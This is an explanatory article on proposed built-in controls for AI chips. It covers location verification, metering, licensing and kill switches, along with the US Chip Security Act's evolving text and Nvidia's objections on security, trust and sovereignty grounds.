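# Civil-liberties and sovereignty objections to built-in controls on AI chips

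## What can an AI chip be made to report, refuse or stop doing?

A built-in control on an AI chip is any feature in the chip's hardware, firmware or required software that lets someone other than its owner check, limit or stop its use. Researchers usually call these features "on-chip" or "hardware-enabled" mechanisms. The best-known proposals come from the United States, where officials want to know what happens to powerful chips after export. Some researchers also hope to use the controls to verify future AI treaties. Chipmakers, Chinese regulators, importing countries and civil libertarians have all objected. Some worry about the chips' security or their users' privacy, and others about the power the controls would give to whoever operates them.

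The weight an objection deserves depends on the control. A chip that confirms once a day that it is still in Malaysia is very different from one that stops working when a foreign ministry lets its licence lapse.

### Chips, keys and signatures

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H200 or its Blackwell line. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China. After a sale, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview, that each transaction gives someone a chance to divert the chip.

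Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip. A chip normally accepts firmware only if the chip's maker has signed it with a signing key, a secret number used to produce digital signatures. The chip checks the signature with a matching public number, which can't be used to make signatures. The maker can therefore use its key to change what a chip does years after selling it, but the owner, who doesn't have the key, cannot.

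In attestation, a chip signs a message about its own identity or state, and someone outside checks it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes the version on Nvidia's H100, a flagship chip of a few years ago. Nvidia fuses secret keys into the chip during manufacture. The chip verifies the signature on its firmware when it starts, and it can then send out a signed report. Cloud companies already use this technology to protect customers who share machines with strangers. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares this to mobile phones. A phone sends its serial number to the network, which refuses to connect it if the number is on a list of stolen phones.

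### Reporting where it is

Location verification only tells an outside party where a chip is. GPS signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out, and they are easy to fake. IAPS cites researchers who faked them for about $200. Most proposals therefore measure how long the chip takes to reply to a landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place.

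The server sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server's clock shows that 10 milliseconds have passed. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the message travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, and the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

How useful this is to a regulator depends on where the landmark server is. If it is in Singapore, a circle of 1,000 km excludes all of mainland China. If it is in Seoul, the same reply proves very little, because the Chinese port of Qingdao is about 600 km away. The Seoul server would need a reply in under 6 milliseconds to rule Qingdao out.

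Delay can only increase the estimated distance. Congestion, an indirect route or an owner who deliberately holds back the reply will lengthen the trip and so enlarge the circle in which the chip could be. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. That detour would make a chip in New York appear much farther from Moscow than it is. No owner can make light travel faster, so holding back a reply never makes a chip in China appear close to a server in Singapore.

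That reasoning assumes the reply came from the chip. Someone who extracts the chip's private key can load it onto a computer beside the landmark server and answer from there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore calls protecting the key the main security issue. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. This method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

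It also assumes that designers use the physical limit, and they have reason not to. Real networks are slower than bare fibre, so a circle drawn from the limit alone is often too big to be useful. An unsigned technical outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests a calibrated curve instead. The landmark servers time messages to one another over known distances and set the curve so that about 95% of the measurements fall under it. This shrinks the circles, but roughly one honest connection in twenty is faster than the curve allows. An owner with a private line free of congestion and detours could also exceed that speed, making the chip look somewhat nearer than it is.

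A designer could instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond. The 10-millisecond reply then yields a circle with a radius of 1,500 km. No radio or satellite link can beat that speed, so nobody could cheat the bound, but honest owners would find it harder to meet. From trials with real network timings, IAPS expected this stricter test to fail chips that were where they should be, perhaps more than half the time.

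A working system would use many landmark servers. In the outline's version, the chip connects to one of them and identifies itself with a certificate that its maker installed at the factory. That server passes the chip's address to others within range. Each server takes a series of timings, typically 20, and keeps the shortest, which is the least affected by congestion. The servers combine their distance estimates to find the region where the chip probably is, and repeat this over hours or days before anyone raises an alarm. The owner has to cooperate throughout, because a data centre's firewall would normally block these messages. An owner can also unplug the chip, in which case the regulator learns only that it has stopped responding.

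The best current figure for how precisely location verification can place a chip is CSET's estimate of about 20 miles (32 km) at best, too coarse to separate neighbouring data centres reliably. The estimate appears in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays an account in Tech Times. Even advocates of tracking quote looser figures. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for a chip-tracking bill called the Chip Security Act, says about 50 miles, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60. Those figures fit the academic tests in the unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips*, where 80 landmark servers in Europe and 450 in the United States located machines to within roughly 100 km. IAPS mentions an algorithm with a median error below 10 km, given excellent landmark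 coverage, but warns that most academic work in this field leaves out adversaries who are trying to hide.

FAI says that locating a chip to within 60 miles (97 km) is enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That is a fair description for Singapore, but it overstates the accuracy near borders. Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad are only about 100 km apart, so a 60-mile error leaves almost no margin for telling them apart.

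Timing still compares well with other ways of catching smugglers. CSET's researchers reviewed five kinds of method, including video inspections and inventory software, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that only timing and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. But no location check can detect a customer in another country renting a chip over the internet, because the chip is still at its documented location.

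### Reporting what it computes

Metering also gives the outside party information, but this information is more intimate because it shows how much computing a chip has done, or what kind. Regulators can use the total. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and developers currently supply the figures themselves.

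The H100 already counts its operations, its memory accesses and its traffic with other chips. According to Ansari, engineers designed these counters for debugging and made them accessible through the firmware, so they would be the weakest choice against an owner who wants to cheat. A stronger meter would put the count in tamper-resistant circuits. FlexHEG, a proposed tamper-proof enclosure with its own processor, would go further by monitoring all the data entering and leaving the chip. Because a large training run may use thousands of chips, any scheme must also add up their readings without counting the same work twice.

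Other proposals would identify the kind of work a chip is doing. Training an AI model leaves a recognisable pattern in power draw, network traffic and memory use, and classifiers have used this pattern to detect training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those results come from settings where users cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against users who disguise their work.

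A more thorough check would have the chip's firmware save snapshots of a model during training and send digital fingerprints of them to a server the inspector trusts. The inspector could later rerun parts of the training to see whether the results match. Protected areas inside the chip might also let a developer prove a single fact, such as that a safety test ran, without handing over the model. Ansari considers the H100's protected area suited to limited tasks on one chip, but not to a full training run.

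### Refusing to run without a licence

Usage licensing gives the outside party a veto. The licence here is a small signed file that the chip itself checks, and it has nothing to do with the paper export licence that a seller obtains from BIS. Ansari describes a detailed circuit design by a researcher named Petrie. One licence in a scheme of that type would go through these steps:

1. The chip generates a random number from electrical noise and sends it to the licensing authority with proof of its identity.
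2. The authority decides whether this chip may go on working. It might look at the registered owner, or at the latest location check.
3. If the answer is yes, the authority writes a licence containing the random number and an allowance of use, and signs it with its signing key.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer hard-wired into permanent memory, and checks that the random number is its own. A forged licence fails on the signature. An expired licence, or one copied from another chip, fails on the number.
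5. The chip runs normally and subtracts from the allowance as it computes.
6. When the allowance reaches zero the chip stops, unless a new licence with a new random number has arrived in the meantime.

Petrie's checking circuit needs only about 40,000 transistors. The design spreads up to 10,000 copies across the chip, each guarding a piece of logic the chip needs to function, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Ten thousand copies would take 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. However, every copy is exposed on the chip's surface, with no single protective boundary around them all.

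Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a gentler version, called offline licensing, in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence runs out. They noted a resemblance to Intel On Demand, a commercial product in which Intel controls access to features of its processors, so there is a precedent for making a chip's abilities depend on outside approval. An export-control version would still be hard to build. One proposal in Congress would have required chips not to start without a proper export licence, and Morales, in *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, judged that significantly more challenging than finding out where a chip is.

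Under such a scheme, the authority can stop a chip by doing nothing. It does not need to find the chip or get a message to it, and the owner gains nothing by disconnecting the machine. For the same reason, the chips will also stop if the authority loses its signing key or goes out of business, even if it did not intend to stop them.

### Stopping on command

Remote disable, often called a kill switch, lets the outside party stop or slow a chip that is already running. The simplest form would be a signed "stop" message, but a chip that is cut off from the internet never receives it. Designers therefore tend to base remote disable on licensing, so that the chip stops if it does not receive permission to keep running.

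This makes the length of the licence very important. If each licence lasts a year, an authority in a dispute with an importing country can threaten a shutdown but cannot carry it out for months. Refusing to renew a licence that lasts only an hour is effectively a command to stop. The same circuits and keys can support either length, so someone has to choose it.

Location checks can also be used to stop a chip. IAPS discusses "region locking", in which a chip shuts down if its location can't be verified, much as some printer cartridges work only in the region where they were sold. A milder version would slow the connections between chips until the owner explains the failed check. These schemes would use the same timing messages as one that only reports location, and would differ only in what the chip does after a failed check. In FlexHEG designs, the device can permanently disable the chip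 by blowing microscopic fuses if sensors detect someone breaking into the enclosure.

### What exists already

Much of the present debate draws on three publications from 2024. In January, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed on-chip governance mechanisms, including operating licences, in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. RAND published the offline-licensing scheme and a plan to let chips exchange data at high speed only within a fixed, pre-approved group. Brass and Aarne argued for timing-based location checks, which they thought would need only software and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is more cautious about the cost, calling it "feasible but non-trivial".

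Location verification has advanced the most since then. FAI reports that a small team of security experts demonstrated it on the H100. Nvidia built its own version into Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that now covers more than 100,000 chips. However, Voltgrid News notes that the attestation it relies on works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The other mechanisms are still mostly proposals. The table combines these developments with Ansari's readiness ratings from April 2026.

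| Mechanism | What the outside party gains | In today's chips | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Knowledge of a rough location | Identity keys, attestation, working software | Wider use and more landmark servers; new hardware only for strong tamper resistance |
| Metering and workload checks | Knowledge of how much computing, or what kind | Counters that firmware can reach | Tamper-resistant meters in new hardware; proven methods for checking training |
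| Usage licensing | A veto | Signed firmware and attestation | Software for a weak version; new circuits for one that resists a determined state |
| Remote disable | The power to stop or slow a chip | The same foundations as licensing | Secure off-switches in new hardware |

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that tracking was not yet viable, and as late as March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible". The spread of Fleet Intelligence makes these claims hard to defend for customers who cooperate, but 100,000 chips held by willing customers cannot show whether tracking would work against a skilled smuggler. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview in which Congressman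 Bill Foster recalled Nvidia's private reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

FAI notes approvingly that a firmware update could in principle add location checks to chips that Nvidia exported years ago. Hardware controls that need new circuits cannot be added to those chips. According to Ansari, the CNAS report estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use.

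## What would US law require of exported chips, and why?

Location verification is the only built-in control that US law is close to requiring, though it may become one option among several. In May 2025 Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House. His first version would have required location checks on every exported AI chip within six months of becoming law. It would also have had the Commerce Department study ways to alter chips obtained by unauthorized users. Under the latest public version, from June 2026, a company might be able to comply by having someone count its chips in person.

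### The evidence of smuggling

Once an advanced chip is abroad, BIS has few ways of finding out where it went, and the sponsors' case begins there.

In March 2026 US prosecutors brought a case over $2.5 billion worth of servers bought by a company in South-East Asia. They alleged that the defendants sent many of the servers on to China and set out dummies, which looked real but didn't work, for auditors to inspect. Auditors can mistake a dummy for a real server when they count machines, but a dummy can't reply to a landmark server because it has no working chip to sign the reply. Three months earlier the Justice Department had announced a smaller case in Texas, involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

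Prosecutions cover only the smuggling that was caught. The Center for a New American Security estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show how well the export controls are working, which is an argument for tracking the chips.

US authorities already track some chips by a cruder method that requires no change to the chip. Reuters reported in August 2025 that they had hidden tracking devices in shipments of AI servers they thought likely to end up in China. Agents have to pick the shipment before it leaves, and a smuggler who finds the tracker can remove it. This surveillance is also narrower than the Chip Security Act's, which would cover every advanced AI chip sold abroad, not only shipments that agents had some reason to suspect.

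Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that smugglers were getting the company's best chips into China. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public admission, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia that US officials are investigating for diverting chips. Huang said he learned of the investigation in 2024. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's inspectors later visited Megaspeed's data centres and got the impression that the company did not want them to look at some of the boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing,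 and Huang testified that he believed it had not diverted chips. He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

The admission shows that smuggling happens, but not how much of it there is. The Megaspeed episode may be better evidence for the sponsors, whoever is right about the company. Nvidia made the chips and had people on site, but it still could not establish whether all the chips were there. Its only remedy was to stop selling. With working location checks, each chip would either have responded from where it was supposed to be or failed to respond, and a customer's reluctance to open a box would have mattered much less.

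Location checks cannot address some of what worries senators. In the opening statement, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott complained about smuggling, third-country intermediaries and "remote access workarounds" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. Congress is dealing with remote access in a separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act.

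### What buyers would get in return

The sponsors also present tracking as good for importing countries. The May 2025 text of Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* suggests that the mechanisms could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to more partners.

The reasoning is sensible. Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia applies to buy 10,000 chips, and an official at BIS thinks the company is probably honest but isn't sure. Today the official can refuse, or approve the sale and rely on occasional inspections. If daily checks could confirm that the chips had not gone to China, the official could approve the sale and find out fairly soon if that was a mistake. An honest buyer would also benefit, even if it disliked being tracked. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the government work with industry to explore location verification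 "to ensure that the chips are not in countries of concern", but it did not propose a mandate.

The bill would require tracking without guaranteeing looser export controls in return. Every version has Commerce send Congress recommendations about relaxing controls for chips with the mechanisms, but Commerce could recommend no relaxation. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a discussion draft from August 2025, also directed Commerce to develop faster licensing for chips with improved mechanisms. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the June 2026 text, replaced this with unspecified "incentives".

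The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) predicts that the bill would increase the number of export licences that BIS denies. Shipments could still grow, since a government that can check on chips might approve exports to more countries while refusing more individual buyers. But an importing country that accepted tracking in the hope of more chips would have no legal claim to them.

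Several companies that sell location technology wrote a letter about tracking in June 2026. They know the technology well, but a mandate would create a market for it, so their assurances deserve as much skepticism as Nvidia's objections.

### How the bill changed

The main changes came in two stages. By August 2025 Huizenga had removed the items most likely to alarm a chip's owner and added the wording about kill switches. By June 2026 the remaining duties were looser and Commerce had more discretion over them.

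| Clause | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What Commerce must be able to check | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Methods listed | None | Audits, certification by US companies, pings, or others | The same, plus attestation by other entities that Commerce finds reliable |
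| Study of workload verification | Yes | No | No |
| Study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Yes | No | No |
| Further mechanisms for "any national security or foreign policy objective" | Yes | Yes | No |
| If Commerce finds further mechanisms appropriate | Must require them | Must require them | May require them |
| Record of each chip's location and end user | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one | Commerce may keep one |
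| Kill switches and geofencing | No mention | Commerce has no duty to require them | Commerce has no duty to require them |
| Chips inside the United States | No mention | No mention | Commerce has no duty to cover them |

The two studies in the May 2025 bill would have covered much more than location. They included workload verification, which checks what a chip is computing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which would include slowing them down or switching them off. Commerce would have had a year to study these methods and then up to two more to require whichever it considered appropriate. It could have chosen them to serve any national security or foreign policy objective, so a secretary of commerce might have justified a mechanism by its usefulness in a trade dispute. People who remember the bill as a kill-switch bill are thinking of this version,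 although the only mechanism it required outright was location verification.

The August draft was meant to add the measure to the previous year's defence bill. Under it, Commerce could still add mechanisms for any foreign policy objective, and still had to require whatever enhancements it identified. A drafter left a question in brackets beside the clause that obliges companies to supply information for the record of chips: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

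In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version requiring a mechanism that could reliably show whether a chip had been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes this wording and criticises the bill as too slow and too weak. In June Huizenga replaced that wording with a requirement that applies only as far as it is "consistent with the recommendations" Commerce has sent to Congress, so the department would help decide how much the bill demands of it.

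The June 2026 requirement is about whether someone has illegally moved a chip to a forbidden country, whereas the 2025 texts were about where the chip is. This less conspicuous change should matter most to a chip's owner, because a system can check for illegal movement while learning much less about the chip's location. For example, a landmark server in Singapore can rule out mainland China without establishing whether the chip is in Johor or Jakarta. A regulator who wanted to intrude as little as possible could keep only the yes-or-no result and discard the other data.

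### What companies would have to do

If the president signed the June text into law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would start an assessment at once and report its proposed mechanisms to Congress by late July 2027. It would publish draft rules for comment by late September and final rules by the end of the year. These are deadlines, so Commerce could act sooner, and Rehman urges people to press it to move much faster.

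The rules would apply to AI chips and computers that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. They would exclude ordinary processors, network switches and anything designed for use outside data centres, such as gaming graphics cards. They would also cover exports to China. The US government still allows some H200 sales there case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), although Nvidia has stopped making those sales. If they resumed, the Commerce Department could record lawful Chinese buyers' chips along with everyone else's.

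A company could then find itself under one of several regimes:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
- Attestation, in the ordinary sense of a signed statement that all the chips are accounted for. The company making it must keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
- Location checks with pings to a landmark server, using software or firmware.
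- Another method, or a mixture, that convinces Commerce that nobody has diverted the chips.

Only the pings are a built-in control as civil libertarians and chipmakers usually understand the term. Audits and signed statements add nothing to the chip itself, so if Commerce relied on them, most objections to built-in controls would not apply to what US law required.

Rehman thinks that would be a mistake, because the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows when the auditor is coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, and Commerce could write surprise visits into its rules. Inspections are the least intrusive option, but the concern about cheating is hard to dismiss, because prosecutors say the defendants in one case had dummies ready to fool inspectors.

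Commerce could require different mechanisms "by geographical region and by party". A company headquartered in the United States could qualify to attest for its own chips if it met the conditions on control, and so could its subsidiaries. A foreign company could do so only if Commerce decided it was reliable. An American cloud company in Malaysia might therefore sign a statement while a Malaysian competitor with the same chips had to answer pings. Officials could defend the difference because the American company is easier to punish, but a foreign government department would still be deciding which businesses in Malaysia to trust.

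If the check fails, the final rule may require companies to tell BIS. They would first have a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, which matters for pings because network congestion or a firewall can make a compliant chip miss a test. The June text also directs Commerce to work out how its rules can apply in countries with data-protection laws or laws that keep data within their borders. It offers those countries "flexibility" but doesn't guarantee that their laws would prevail.

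### What powers remain

The sponsors cut a good deal from the bill, but the June amendment still contains three broad powers and is ambiguous about kill switches.

Commerce may still keep a record of covered chips, with "the location and current end-user of each". A ping that establishes only that a chip is outside China would satisfy the narrower requirement described above, but it would not provide the location needed for this record. Commerce has separate authority to demand that information. In May 2025 that authority covered only people who held an export licence or similar authorisation. It now covers anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips.

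Huizenga's bill also does not define "end-user". The meaning is clear enough for a company that runs its own models, but a neocloud may rent the same chip to a pharmaceutical firm one day and a newspaper the next. The record would list data centres and their operators if the end-user is the neocloud, but it would show who used the chips and when if the end-user is the tenant. The first reading is more natural because the bill concerns the movement of goods, but Congress could settle the question by adding a one-sentence definition.

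The second power is to add "enhanced" mechanisms. Commerce must look for possible improvements within two years and again in each of the following three years. If it finds one appropriate, it has up to two more years to require it on exported chips. The purposes are much narrower than in 2025: compliance with export law, detecting diversion, finding smuggling intermediaries, protecting US technological leadership and making the system run properly. But the methods Commerce must study still include any it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". Workload verification is no longer listed by name, but a determined secretary could bring it back under that phrase.

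The commerce secretary could also add destinations of concern. The definition covers countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and "any other country determined by the Secretary". The amendment sets no criteria for this decision and does not require the secretary to notify Congress. Waiving the Act's requirements would be far harder. The secretary would have to consult three other departments, find that the mechanisms burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and show that other export powers have failed to deal with foreign competition. Congress would then get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

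A country that depends on American chips has reason to notice that the US could name it as a restricted destination. Doing so would not make the chips already there illegal or turn them off, because the mechanism tests for illegal diversion. But chips sold to its neighbours would then have to be checked for diversion to that country.

### Does the bill rule out a kill switch?

Under the June amendment, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means limiting a chip to a permitted area, as region locking does. The same rule covers other measures, including location checks that need physical changes to hardware and any requirement for chips inside the United States.

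A law that does not direct an official to do something may still allow it. The sentence therefore removes any duty to require a kill switch, but whether Commerce has the power to require one depends on the rest of the section.

The bill could be read to let Commerce require chips to have an off switch. Its definition of a chip security mechanism includes anything "hardware-enabled", and Commerce may require enhanced mechanisms after studying any method it thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. Switching off a stolen chip is a direct way to prevent such use.

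A company could make a good case against such a rule. Most of the purposes Congress listed concern detection and compliance. Commerce must also weigh each method's effect on performance and the new vulnerabilities it might create, and give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. The company could add that Congress chose to mention kill switches and so presumably didn't expect the department to impose them. The company seems to have the better argument about what Congress intended, though the literal words favor Commerce.

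A court might never hear this argument, because the June amendment applies to the new system a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that largely exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which people challenge federal agencies in court. A chipmaker could still bring constitutional claims, but not the ordinary complaint that an agency had misread its instructions. The wording therefore matters more than it would in most regulatory laws. Congress would be more likely to hold a secretary to its intentions if it replaced "direct" with "authorize".

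Even that would leave a gap, because the sentence concerns only "this section" and the amendment leaves the government's other export-control powers as they are. BIS already decides whether to grant each licence, and the Congressional Budget Office points out that exporters have no presumption of approval. BIS can therefore ask for a great deal before it approves a licence. A firm prohibition would also have to cover conditions on export licences.

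The same weak phrasing is less worrying for chips inside the United States. Commerce's powers to require mechanisms apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers in foreign countries, so the section gives the secretary no basis for tracking chips in Virginia. However, the protection against hardware changes covers only location checks, so the power to require enhanced mechanisms could still extend to new circuits for some other purpose.

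None of this shows that Commerce wants a kill switch. The bill's sponsors removed the study of ways to modify chips, which suggests the opposite. But the amendment would outlast the people who negotiated it, so a country deciding whether to build its AI industry on American chips has to consider future commerce secretaries as well as the current one.

### The cost, the votes and the defence bill

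The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. A unanimous vote is unusual for a measure that the chip industry opposed, and softening the text helped secure it.

On 1 May, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $12 million for 2026 to 2031. Nearly all of it would pay for ten more staff at BIS, at an average of $240,000 each a year, to write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people could not also inspect the world's data centres or run a global network of landmark servers. Chipmakers, cloud companies and contractors would presumably do most of the checking, and would then hold much of the information.

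The budget office's estimate leaves out what those companies would spend on putting security mechanisms on chips that need an export licence. Nobody is entitled to a licence, so the law does not count the conditions for getting one as a mandate. The office counted only the requirement for other companies in the supply chain to hand over information, which it expected them to have already. It placed the cost of that requirement below $214 million, the 2026 threshold above which federal law requires it to flag a burden on the private sector.

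Huizenga filed the June text as an amendment to the House's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The House passed that version on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that in November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version. The others were the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

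House and Senate leaders agreed to put all three into the final package. Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, signed off on 3 December, shortly before the hearing with Huang. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has an excellent chance of becoming law in some form.

Congress had not released the final wording by 4 December. Faisal, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes a measure that would have Commerce require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests companies may still have an alternative to pings. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Her description fits a country-level check like the one in the June amendment. Neither description covers the record of end users, the power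 to name further destinations, or whether the kill-switch sentence still depends on the word "direct".

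## Why did Nvidia refuse built-in controls, and what does it now require of customers?

Nvidia refused in August 2025 to build kill switches into its chips, and it still refuses, but it now requires some customers to use software that can show which country a chip is in. It announced the software as optional in December 2025. On 30 November 2026 it said that neoclouds (companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States must use it. The original refusal was mostly about switching chips off, so it conflicts with the new requirement less than it seems to, though the two do conflict over the customer's consent.

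### Reber's case against kill switches

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post of 5 August 2025. He needed to convince the Chinese government that Nvidia's chips contained no hidden controls, and the US government that it shouldn't require any. Days earlier, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. In the US, the White House was considering chip tracking, and the Justice Department announced the arrest of two Chinese nationals on smuggling allegations the week of the post, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

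Reber's first objection was that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Engineers usually protect a system in layers, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. A kill switch undermines this because it is designed to let one valid command stop a chip, whatever the owner has done to protect it. Anyone who stole the means of issuing that command could stop other people's machines. Reber listed some uses of Nvidia's processors, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and casino machines.

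The draft Chip Security Act would not have covered most of the items on the list. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that it excluded consumer hardware and "edge" devices, which do their computing outside data centres. A switch in data-centre chips could still interrupt a hospital that relies on a cloud service, so the argument holds for some of the examples.

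Reber also argued that a deliberate remote control is the same kind of flaw as Spectre and Meltdown, weaknesses in ordinary processors that let a malicious program read data it should not have been able to reach. When researchers found those weaknesses, companies and governments hurried to fix them. Reber said, without naming a specific law, that "established law" requires companies to fix vulnerabilities and not to create them.

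A supporter of controls would deny that an authorised control is a vulnerability. A hotel room that opens to the manager's card as well as the guest's is less secure than a room with one card, but hotels have good reasons for the arrangement and guests know about it. Reber's objection to "secret" backdoors doesn't apply to a control that Congress has debated and published. His stronger argument is that attackers can exploit a control even when there are good reasons for it, just as a thief can use the manager's card.

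Reber also warned that built-in controls would destroy trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip promoted by the US government in 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Even if nobody hacked the controls, a bank in Brazil might avoid an American chip because an American official could lawfully turn it off. This argument is also the one that best fits Nvidia's interest in selling chips.

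Finally, Reber tried to distinguish the software Nvidia supports from the controls it rejects. Some people had defended a kill switch by comparing it to "find my phone" or to erasing a lost phone remotely. Reber replied that those features are optional and controlled by the phone's user. He said Nvidia has always supported diagnostic and monitoring software that runs with "the user's knowledge and consent". He compared a chip with a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

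Reber conflated whether a feature is in software or hardware with who decides whether to use it. A data-centre owner could want a hardware switch for disabling its own stolen machines, with a key that nobody else holds. A supplier could also make software compulsory, as Nvidia has now done.

### What he left unanswered

Reber's post responds to remote disable and to any licensing scheme that works like it. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, proposed one such scheme. His rules would keep chips from starting up without a proper export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Reber's objections apply well to that plan because an authority that can withhold permission to start can also turn a chip off.

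The arguments in Reber's post fit the Chip Security Act less well. The only technology the Act required outright at the time was location verification, which the post barely discusses. The word "spyware" appears in the title and in the denial at the end, but Reber gives no argument that it would be dangerous for a chip to report its country. Someone who stole the key for a location check might learn roughly where a chip was, or make it seem to be elsewhere, but that would not shut down a radar system.

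CSIS noted that the draft avoided language suggesting mandatory kill switches and called for a study before any measures such as slowing chips down. Reber was therefore arguing against something the bill might have led to, which was reasonable because the May 2025 text would have let the Commerce Department require what the study recommended. But his post offers little help in judging whether location checks alone are acceptable. Only its argument about trust applies easily to them, since a buyer can also resent having its chips located.

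### The optional tool and the industry's objection

In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, to help data centres find overheating chips, wasted power and failing parts. It described the software as an "optional service" that customers could install themselves. The company repeated that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. It also confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in. All of this was consistent with Reber's earlier defence of this kind of optional software.

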